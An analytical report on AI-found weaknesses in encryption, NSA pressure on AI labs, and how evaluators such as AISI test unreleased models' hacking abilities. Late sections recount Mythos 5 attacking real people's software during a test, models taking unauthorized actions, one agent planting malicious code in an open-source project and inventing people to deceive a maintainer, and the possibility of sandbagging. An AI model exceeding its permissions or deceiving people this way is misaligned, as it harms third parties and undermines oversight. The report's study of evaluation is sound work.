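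Both became news in the same week, and the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) warned in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people were confusing them. The timeline below separates them. The dates when Anthropic and Google paused their research come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, as relayed by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*.

| 2026 | Lattice results | Weaknesses in current encryption |
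|---|---|---|
| Summer | | AI companies begin private talks with the US government |
| October | | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold |
| November | | Google all but stops its own |
| November 16 | Anthropic shares drafts with several cryptographers | |
| November 29 | A new review group, CIRG, attracts attention amid rumors | |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes the papers and CIRG its assessment | The Information reports that OpenAI has paused its research |
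| December 2 | | US agencies reveal that the weaknesses exist |
| December 3 | NIST says it still trusts its new standards | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for a pause |
| December 5 | | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm the weaknesses |
| December 6 | | Reuters reports that the NSA wants lasting restrictions |

### HAWK, published in full

Anthropic had already published one attack in full. On July 28 it released a method its Claude Mythos model had found for breaking HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Publication endangered no one because nobody had deployed HAWK.

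The cryptographer Matthew Green, who later joined CIRG, explained the attack in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026). The attack roughly halves HAWK's strength in bits. For example, if a forger previously needed 2^128 steps, 2^64 would now be enough. Doubling the key size would restore the strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

HAWK's designers had published a weakened version as a challenge, and Anthropic's code broke it in a few hours. Outsiders could easily confirm the result by running the code. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

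Anthropic also published a slightly faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. AES scrambles data in at least ten rounds, and the attack works against seven. It needs 2^89 operations, and the victim would first have to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing. Nobody can run such an attack, so experts have to check the analysis on paper. Green warned that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A computer-checked proof helps, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one intended.

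As with the AES attack, no bank could test the lattice results by running a program, so outside experts had useful work to do.

### What Anthropic found about lattices

A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper, but often in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a position slightly off the grid is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds. An encryption scheme can use that difficulty to hide a message.

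*Structured* lattices repeat a pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit it. NIST, which sets US encryption standards, chose structured lattices for ML-KEM, which sets up secret keys, and for ML-DSA, which signs data. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that already use ML-KEM.

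Anthropic found a quantum attack in which the number of steps grows much more slowly with the size of the repeating blocks, *n*, than it does in earlier attacks. The earlier attacks take exponentially many steps, meaning that *n* itself appears in the exponent, whereas the new attack's exponent contains only the logarithm of *n*. The table shows how the two would compare if the old attack took 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one took *n*^(20 log₂ *n*). These figures are illustrative, but they follow the pattern Anthropic reported.

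| Block size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2048 | 2^2880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8192 | 2^3920 |

The new attack is better than earlier attacks only when the blocks are very large. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size *n* at 256 and get extra security by adding more blocks, so their blocks never get that large.

Aaronson nevertheless considered it a huge development, because cryptographers could no longer assume that these structured problems are hard for quantum computers. He also pointed out that researchers often reduce the constants, such as the 20 in the example, that make a new algorithm impractical.

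### What CIRG checked and what it took on trust

Anthropic gave the drafts to "several" of the 21 members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out the same day as the papers.

CIRG used AI models to make the attack as efficient as it could, then made its own estimate of the computation required. Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second for 14 billion years would complete only about 2^118. The best earlier attacks are also far from practical, but they need vastly less computation.

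CIRG called the attack itself Anthropic's "claim" and did not say that its members had verified the whole proof. This hardly matters for a bank, because the attack is impractical if the proof is right and may not exist if it's wrong.

The bank should be more careful with the part of the assessment that covers attacks Anthropic didn't find. Anthropic said it had found no better attack that runs on an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG repeated this on Anthropic's word and called it "meaningful evidence" that unstructured lattices are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard Anthropic looked. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 20% chance that a serious attack on unstructured lattices exists. If Anthropic's search had a 50% chance of finding such an attack, its failure should lower the bank's estimate to about 11%. If the search had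 only a 5% chance, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. CIRG seems to have recognized this problem, since it urged AI laboratories to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each.

CIRG advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It told adopters to choose the highest security level they could support, to consider combining schemes based on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It also wanted NIST to standardize more alternatives, even less efficient ones. This was sensible, because CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, and other researchers had recently found slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer.

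Ryan, of Trail of Bits, had simpler advice for organizations already using the new standards, telling them, "Right now, do nothing." He thought a mistake in a hurried change was more likely to expose their data than doing nothing. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. NIST was defending its own work, but CIRG and Trail of Bits, which had not chosen the standards, reached the same conclusion.

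### Two weeks of rumors

By late November, less than two weeks after AI laboratories began withholding the results, people on social media were speculating that the laboratories had broken RSA or the signatures that protect cryptocurrencies.

CIRG's appearance made this worse. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, shared a link to its website, which promised a statement. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Weis then had to explain that CIRG was independent of Anthropic and that he hadn't meant to hint at anything. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a CIRG member, wrote that some of the rumors were "blown up" and others "flat out wrong", but readers could not tell which rumors he meant or whether he was one of the members who had seen the drafts.

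A review group that had existed for years could have worked on the drafts without attracting attention, but this one was formed in the middle of a rumor, with a statement on the way, so its existence was a clue. Charles Hoskinson then posted the hash from which others guessed the paper's title.

Aaronson could not see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumors began, given that it posed no imminent threat. His objection is a good one, because no attacker has a computer that could run the attack. The best argument for the delay is that it gave CIRG time to prepare its estimate, so readers could see as soon as the papers came out that independent cryptographers thought the attack impractical. Without that assessment, a paper by an AI company about breaking the new encryption standards would probably have caused more alarm. But once the rumors had become worse than the truth,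 releasing the paper a few days before the assessment was ready would have done less harm than staying silent.

### The unpublished weaknesses

The talks about encryption in current use had started months earlier. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

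On December 2 the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It also told them to remove several older methods, including some that websites widely use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

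Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's call. British and Australian agencies also urged a faster transition, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. This support doesn't show that the organizations had seen any evidence of the new weaknesses, because faster upgrades were already good advice.

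On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published the joint statement in which it and OpenAI confirmed that they had found the weaknesses separately. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's new standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

As of December 7, nobody outside the companies and the US government was publicly known to have checked the weaknesses. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious, but a briefing doesn't necessarily involve testing the claim. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. NIST's expression of confidence and CIRG's assessment both concerned the research that Anthropic had reported, apparently the lattice papers.

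The government is therefore the only known check on the companies. It did not describe what it had done, so outsiders can't tell whether its experts reproduced the results or mostly listened to the companies explain them. The reassurance also rests partly on the companies' own opinion, because the government's agencies reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies".

The companies' own plans are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI said they had moved the deadline for upgrading their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. In 2008 David Dagon argued that so many vendors would not have patched the DNS flaw together for no reason. Similarly, the AI companies probably would not have moved their deadlines without a reason. This argument is weaker for now because they have only announced a plan, whereas outsiders could see the DNS patches.

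That two companies found weaknesses separately is also some evidence, but it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same one. If they did, each discovery supports the other, and a third laboratory could probably find the weakness too. Otherwise, only the company that made the discovery and the government support each claim.

The NSA might want to exploit a weakness itself, so its warning is more credible than its reassurance that there is no immediate threat. The companies say the weaknesses have always existed, and Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them, which only people with access to classified information could answer.

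### How much the public guessed

None of the official statements named an algorithm, but people quickly found clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which methods the NSA wanted removed. According to Soghoian, Valsorda inferred that the secret might be a way to break common 256-bit elliptic curves without a quantum computer. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, one such curve, was broken. Prince had advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

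These reports may be wrong. They also don't show that anyone can read private messages. Cryptographers call a method broken when an attack on it takes fewer steps than it should, even if nobody could carry out the attack. Attacking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^110 steps would be about 260,000 times faster, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40 million years to finish it.

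Even so, the guidance had revealed a useful clue, much as OpenBSD's early patch could have. The NSA could hardly avoid this, because it had to name the methods it wanted people to remove. It could have hidden the clue by listing every method that the new standards will replace, but the guidance would then have been less useful to operators who need to know what to remove first.

### What a bank could conclude at each date

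On November 29, a bank had only rumors and a new group's website to rely on, so it could reasonably do no more than check that its list of encryption methods was up to date.

On November 30 it learned quite a lot about the lattice results. It could read the papers or, more realistically, CIRG's assessment, and conclude that it should continue its planned move to the new standards.

From the December 2 announcement, the bank learned that some current encryption was weaker than people had thought, but not which encryption or by how much. The announcement was also easy to misread. Two days earlier the bank had heard about an attack on the new encryption, and now the NSA was telling operators to adopt the new encryption faster. Someone who thought both stories were about the same discovery might have decided to wait before adopting it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption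 warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly. The Financial Times reported that unpublished findings, not the lattice papers, had prompted the warning, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

In the joint statement of December 5, the companies said that the new standards did not have the same weaknesses. This was the bank's first official answer to its most important question.

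By then the bank could make a reasonable decision without knowing the secret. RSA and elliptic curves have the same replacement, so it didn't need to know which had the weakness. Suppose finishing the upgrade in 2027 instead of 2030 would cost an extra $4 million, and a practical attack before 2030 would cost the bank $50 million. The bank should speed up if it thinks the chance of such an attack is above 8%. The warnings make 8% look much more plausible than it did in October, though they don't include a probability.

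The missing details matter more to organizations deciding when to replace or upgrade their systems. A company whose devices can't accept new encryption needs to know whether to replace them this year, and a hospital with a limited budget needs to know which system to upgrade first. Soghoian feared that people without this information would panic and rush their upgrades, which would cost more and could take important systems offline.

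On December 2, a regulator could conclude that it should ask the banks for their upgrade plans. It still could not judge whether the AI companies had described the danger accurately, because no independent party had confirmed their account.

### Who knew early and what they stood to gain

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged during these events and cybersecurity stocks soared. Anyone with information that other traders lacked could have made money.

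The unpublished weaknesses were the more valuable secret for this purpose because Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves, not lattices. Some staff at the AI companies, government officials and people at companies such as Cloudflare knew at least part of that secret. Cloudflare sells security services, so it stood to benefit from its chief executive's advice to treat the matter as serious, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

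People who had read the lattice drafts had a different advantage. They knew the result posed no near-term threat, so they could buy cheaply if rumors about it pushed a price down too far. But buying would have been risky unless they also knew about the other weaknesses.

CIRG lists its members' affiliations and says that they serve in a personal capacity. Most are academics. Justin Thaler also works with a16z, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in cryptocurrency. Jonathan Rouach works with QEDIT, a zero-knowledge proof company, and Vaikuntanathan works with Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it and usually relies on structured lattices. Hoskinson, who is not on CIRG's list, founded the cryptocurrency Cardano.

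None of this shows that anyone traded on the results or slanted a judgment. Companies hire cryptographers for the same expertise that makes them useful reviewers, so excluding everyone with a commercial tie would leave fewer people able to do the work. But CIRG did not say which members had seen the drafts, and its list does not cover what members own. Readers therefore can't tell whether anyone who helped write the assessment would have lost money if it had been more alarming.

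CIRG's main recommendations count in its favor. It encouraged people to hedge against a failure of structured lattices and to develop alternatives, which a company selling products based on structured lattices would have little reason to promote.

### Who should control the research

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit future work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. Reuters' sources said Google had also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the joint statement of December 5 did not mention a pause.

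The NSA has since proposed longer-lasting rules. People doing sensitive code-breaking work in the AI industry would need US security clearances, companies would limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see important findings first.

The best argument for state control is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI, which are responsible for their own security, remained vulnerable to state hackers. A pause is in one sense the safest protection, because nobody can steal a result that doesn't exist yet. VandeHei also considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to deal with an encryption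 crisis, and describes the cooperation so far as "smart, proactive thinking".

But the NSA has lost dangerous secrets too, including EternalBlue. Seeing results first would also let the agency exploit a weakness before anyone who could fix it knew about it. And a company that needs the government's permission to continue its research could not ignore the agency's advice the way authors could when they sent it their papers for review around 1980.

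The AI companies argue they test their models' code-breaking abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards so that their models don't help others develop attacks. These are reasonable arguments for doing the research, but weaker ones for letting the companies decide alone what the public hears. The companies say they consulted the government closely on that decision.

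The cryptographer Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to fix them. But she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality. The company benefits when people value cryptography, but it could lose customers if researchers found a serious attack on lattices, so her call for more attempts to break encryption is partly against her own interest.

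Others object to the secrecy as well as the restrictions. Soghoian thinks telling AI laboratories to stop is unwise and won't work. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST speaking publicly for the government because much of the field distrusts the NSA. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts also believe the restrictions would harm national security.

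A pause helps defenders only if they upgrade before someone else makes the same discovery. A vendor can often patch a software flaw within a 90-day embargo, but replacing an encryption method takes much longer. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which understand the danger and have plenty of money, don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. It makes sense to withhold the method for now, but a secret this valuable may well leak before then, so plans shouldn't depend on it lasting until everyone has upgraded.

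The clearance requirement could also make the findings harder to check. The US government generally gives clearances only to its own citizens, and at least five of CIRG's 21 members work at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France. Members who got a clearance could examine the evidence but would need the government's permission to tell a bank what they found.

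## What can outside evaluators now confirm about unreleased models?

No independent party is publicly known to have checked the unpublished code-breaking results, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did check an earlier claim about hacking. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities" (quoted in CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*). AISI tested the model and published its results that month.

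Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Its Project Glasswing gave selected technology and security companies early access, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. By April 16 Anthropic was planning to give British financial institutions access too, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

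Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that the claim has two parts, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. Finding a vulnerability means spotting the weak line of code, while exploiting it means working out an input that uses the weakness to achieve something, such as control of the machine. An attacker needs both skills, and a model could be much better at one than the other.

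### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began by testing Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI averaged the results of five runs, each with up to 50 million tokens.

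These tasks test separate skills, but a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where the attacker must complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

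The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way, so the failure is weak evidence about how well it can attack such equipment.

Both networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no staff defending them and lacked common defensive software. AISI also gave the model network access at the start and didn't penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

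The AI Security Institute (AISI) later received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model from later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. According to Epoch AI, Glasswing companies had received the stronger version on April 7, so AISI's first results seem to have understated the capabilities of the model those companies were already using. Some outsiders had compared the weaker version with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found them about equal, and concluded that Anthropic was exaggerating.

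### How much ten attempts can show

Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that the model's true success rate is 30%. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the observed success rate and *n* the number of attempts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or roughly 11% to 60%. The newer checkpoint's six successes give an interval of 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the first. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The improvement on The Last Ones is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better, though the first ever completion of Cooling Tower strengthens the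 case.

AISI would need about 80 attempts to measure a 30% success rate to within ten percentage points. At 100 million tokens per attempt, testing one model on one simulation could take eight billion tokens.

A bank can know that the capability exists without that precision. Even if the true rate were only 11%, an attacker with ten independent tries would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real bank, though, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff. The sampling error matters more to someone who wants to rank models or estimate how fast they are improving.

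### What AISI confirmed and what it left open

| Part of the claim | What AISI tested | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can exploit flaws | Capture-the-flag tasks and a full network takeover | Whether it can beat active defenders |
| It can find unknown flaws in widely used software | Finding weaknesses in prepared targets only | How it compares with earlier models on real software |
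| It surpasses almost all humans | Estimates of how long people would need | How often skilled people would succeed at the same tasks |
| It is too dangerous to release | No direct test | How much harm a release would cause |

Other evidence helps with the first two rows. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). This is good evidence for Anthropic's claim of a leap, although some of the scores came from Anthropic.

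The evidence of a leap in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organizations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had just paid for an enormous search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In the curl project's code, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools.

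Curl is one unusually well-checked program, so the results from it don't show that the model adds little elsewhere. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI seems right that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Since people have to check each report, that could still save defenders a lot of time.

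### Three levels of access

How much an evaluator can conclude depends partly on what the developer lets it see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the safeguards off and the model's written reasoning visible | The model can do at least what it did in the test |
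| Some internal information ("grey-box") | Also see how likely the model was to choose other words, and retrain it on new examples | A better estimate of rare behavior and of the most the model can do |
| The weights and everything computed from them ("white-box") | Also read and change the model's internal activity, and retrain it in any way | The best available evidence about hidden abilities, though still no proof that one is absent |

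AISI needed only queries to show that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network. Deeper access helps more when the behavior is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator limited to queries would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With access to the model's output probabilities, the evaluator could read the answer's probability directly.

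Retraining a model can reveal abilities that ordinary questions miss, for example by removing its tendency to refuse. It also creates a version that would be more dangerous if it leaked. Evaluators with internal access might also work out parts of the model's design, or even copy the model. The developer can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed commercial model with full access.

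Evaluators also need time and information. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones or repeat those that failed for technical reasons. Developers can also share their internal results, though sometimes they share only a summary. For instance, OpenAI told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that its internal results were consistent with METR's findings, but METR had to take this on trust.

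### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a success

A model may fail a test for a dangerous capability because of poor elicitation, such as too small a token budget, rather than a lack of skill. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The evaluator's test detects the capability 40% of the time when it exists and wrongly reports it 1% of the time when it doesn't. If the model passes, the estimate should rise to about 98%, but if it fails, the estimate should drop only to about 38%. If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 90%, a failure would lower the estimate to about 9%.

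Small samples add to the problem. When a model fails all ten attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate still extends to 28%, close to the rate at which the newer checkpoint later completed Cooling Tower.

In another series of tests, AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. To compare models fairly across years, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple supporting software, and it acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do. Even so, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, so the tests had become too easy to measure its limit.

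Failures also go out of date quickly, so a bank can learn very little about this year's models from one that failed last year's test. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of these tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, which is an almost sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. It could even hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI studied a related problem after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in recreations of the test, the model often reasoned without good grounds that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said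 that attacking would harm real people. So its stated belief that nothing was real is a poor guide to what it would do outside a test. The study doesn't show that Mythos 5 hid any ability.

Elicitation is less of a problem when a developer says that its model is dangerous, because a developer that wants an evaluator to confirm the danger has good reason to supply its best prompts and tools. If the evaluator still can't reproduce the result, the claim is probably exaggerated. A failed test is less informative when the developer wants its model to look safe, because it then has no such reason to help. A bank needs to know how much the developer helped before it draws any conclusion from a failed test.

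### Who decides whether AISI can test a model

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, and the institute used to get a good deal of it. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and had improved its safeguards because of their findings.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. According to the Financial Times, as cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a major model had bypassed AISI before launch, and comparable US organizations had access. British officials feared a wider turn toward protectionism. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson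 said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. In its announcement, it said only that Mythos 5.1 was available to some US organizations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. A likely reason emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave a second reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI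 Security Institute*).

That doesn't fully explain the case of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had also restricted the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organizations after a government review, yet AISI could test that model (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the White House has since dropped its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) says developers can again give AISI early access without defying the administration. But developers are still free to withhold that access.

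Miles Brundage called the treatment of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought Washington might see early British access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

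Newton-Rex is right about the weakness, but a British law would solve only part of the problem. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model there, but it would have much less power over an American developer that withholds its model from sale, which is when outsiders most need someone to check the developer's claim.

### The secret US framework

The US government has more power over these developers, but it tells the public less about what it finds. In June 2026 an executive order directed national security agencies to create classified tests, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). That month the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked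 an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. By July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026).

The framework for these tests is voluntary, and the White House decided in August not to publish it. The public therefore doesn't know which companies take part, what criteria the evaluators use or which "trusted partners" get early access (Londoño, *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, 2026). Senators asked which agencies would decide whether a model was a security risk, whether independent experts would take part and how a developer could appeal (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Organizations on the left and the right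 asked the government to release the framework.

CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, including some that developers never released (PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*). According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports, but it will probably keep testing models for the government. It may therefore be able to confirm a developer's claim to other agencies but not to private relying parties such as banks.

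Constantin relays a report from Axios' Jim VandeHei that the NSA also examines unreleased models, more thoroughly than the public knew, and occasionally slows their release. VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime and reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. If these reports are right, the government has sometimes found an unreleased model worrying enough to act. But a bank that learned of a rejection couldn't tell whether the model was good at hacking, had weak safeguards or was simply one the government wanted to keep from foreigners.

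### The case for keeping tests confidential

Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of this testing secret. A detailed report could help attackers choose targets and prompts. Developers could train on published test questions, even by accident, which would make the scores meaningless. Government evaluators may also want to use classified knowledge of real attacks. Developers may share more with an evaluator that can keep information confidential.

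Giving more evaluators access carries risks. In AISI's July tests, models took 19 unauthorized actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. The code was rejected, and investigators found no real-world harm. Still, a government could reasonably want fewer organizations to run such tests, or at least stricter controls on those that run them.

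These arguments justify hiding the test questions, the successful attacks and perhaps some results until defenders have had time to prepare. They are much weaker reasons to hide who does the testing or what counts as a dangerous model. Londoño accepts that attackers shouldn't see sensitive details, but argues that the government could withhold those and still publish the definitions and criteria. AISI's report on Mythos Preview supports this view, since it included success rates, budgets and limitations but no working attack. Anthropic had already announced the capability, so the report also gave attackers little new reason to look for it.

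### Private evaluators

METR and Apollo Research are among the few private organizations that test the most advanced models. METR specializes in testing how well models work on their own, and Apollo in testing whether they scheme against their developers. A private evaluator can concentrate on one such problem, but it generally lacks access to a government's classified information.

Separate evaluators are more useful when their results can be compared. METR's software engineering tests imply that the length of tasks that models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's figure of 4.7 months for cybersecurity. The skills overlap and the two organizations included somewhat different models, so neither figure directly confirms the other. But the agreement makes it less likely that the rapid progress is a quirk of AISI's tasks.

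Other private results reach the public through the developer. The security company Irregular built a test of complete cyberattacks. Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, compared with 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a later model that Anthropic did release. Anthropic published these scores in its announcement of Mythos 5. Epoch AI checked with Irregular that different developers' scores were comparable, which makes them more credible, but Anthropic still chose when to publish its own. Private evaluators can also make dangerous mistakes. IT Pro has linked Irregular to the misconfigured tests behind incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

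*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessors can check the developer's own work, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. To repeat a developer's result, an assessor needs nearly the same model and the original prompts and scoring rules. The Forum concedes that this may be impossible when the method reveals something sensitive, as it would for many withheld capabilities. AISI avoided this problem with Mythos Preview by using its own tests, which let it confirm that the model was a capable attacker without repeating any of Anthropic's unpublished attacks.

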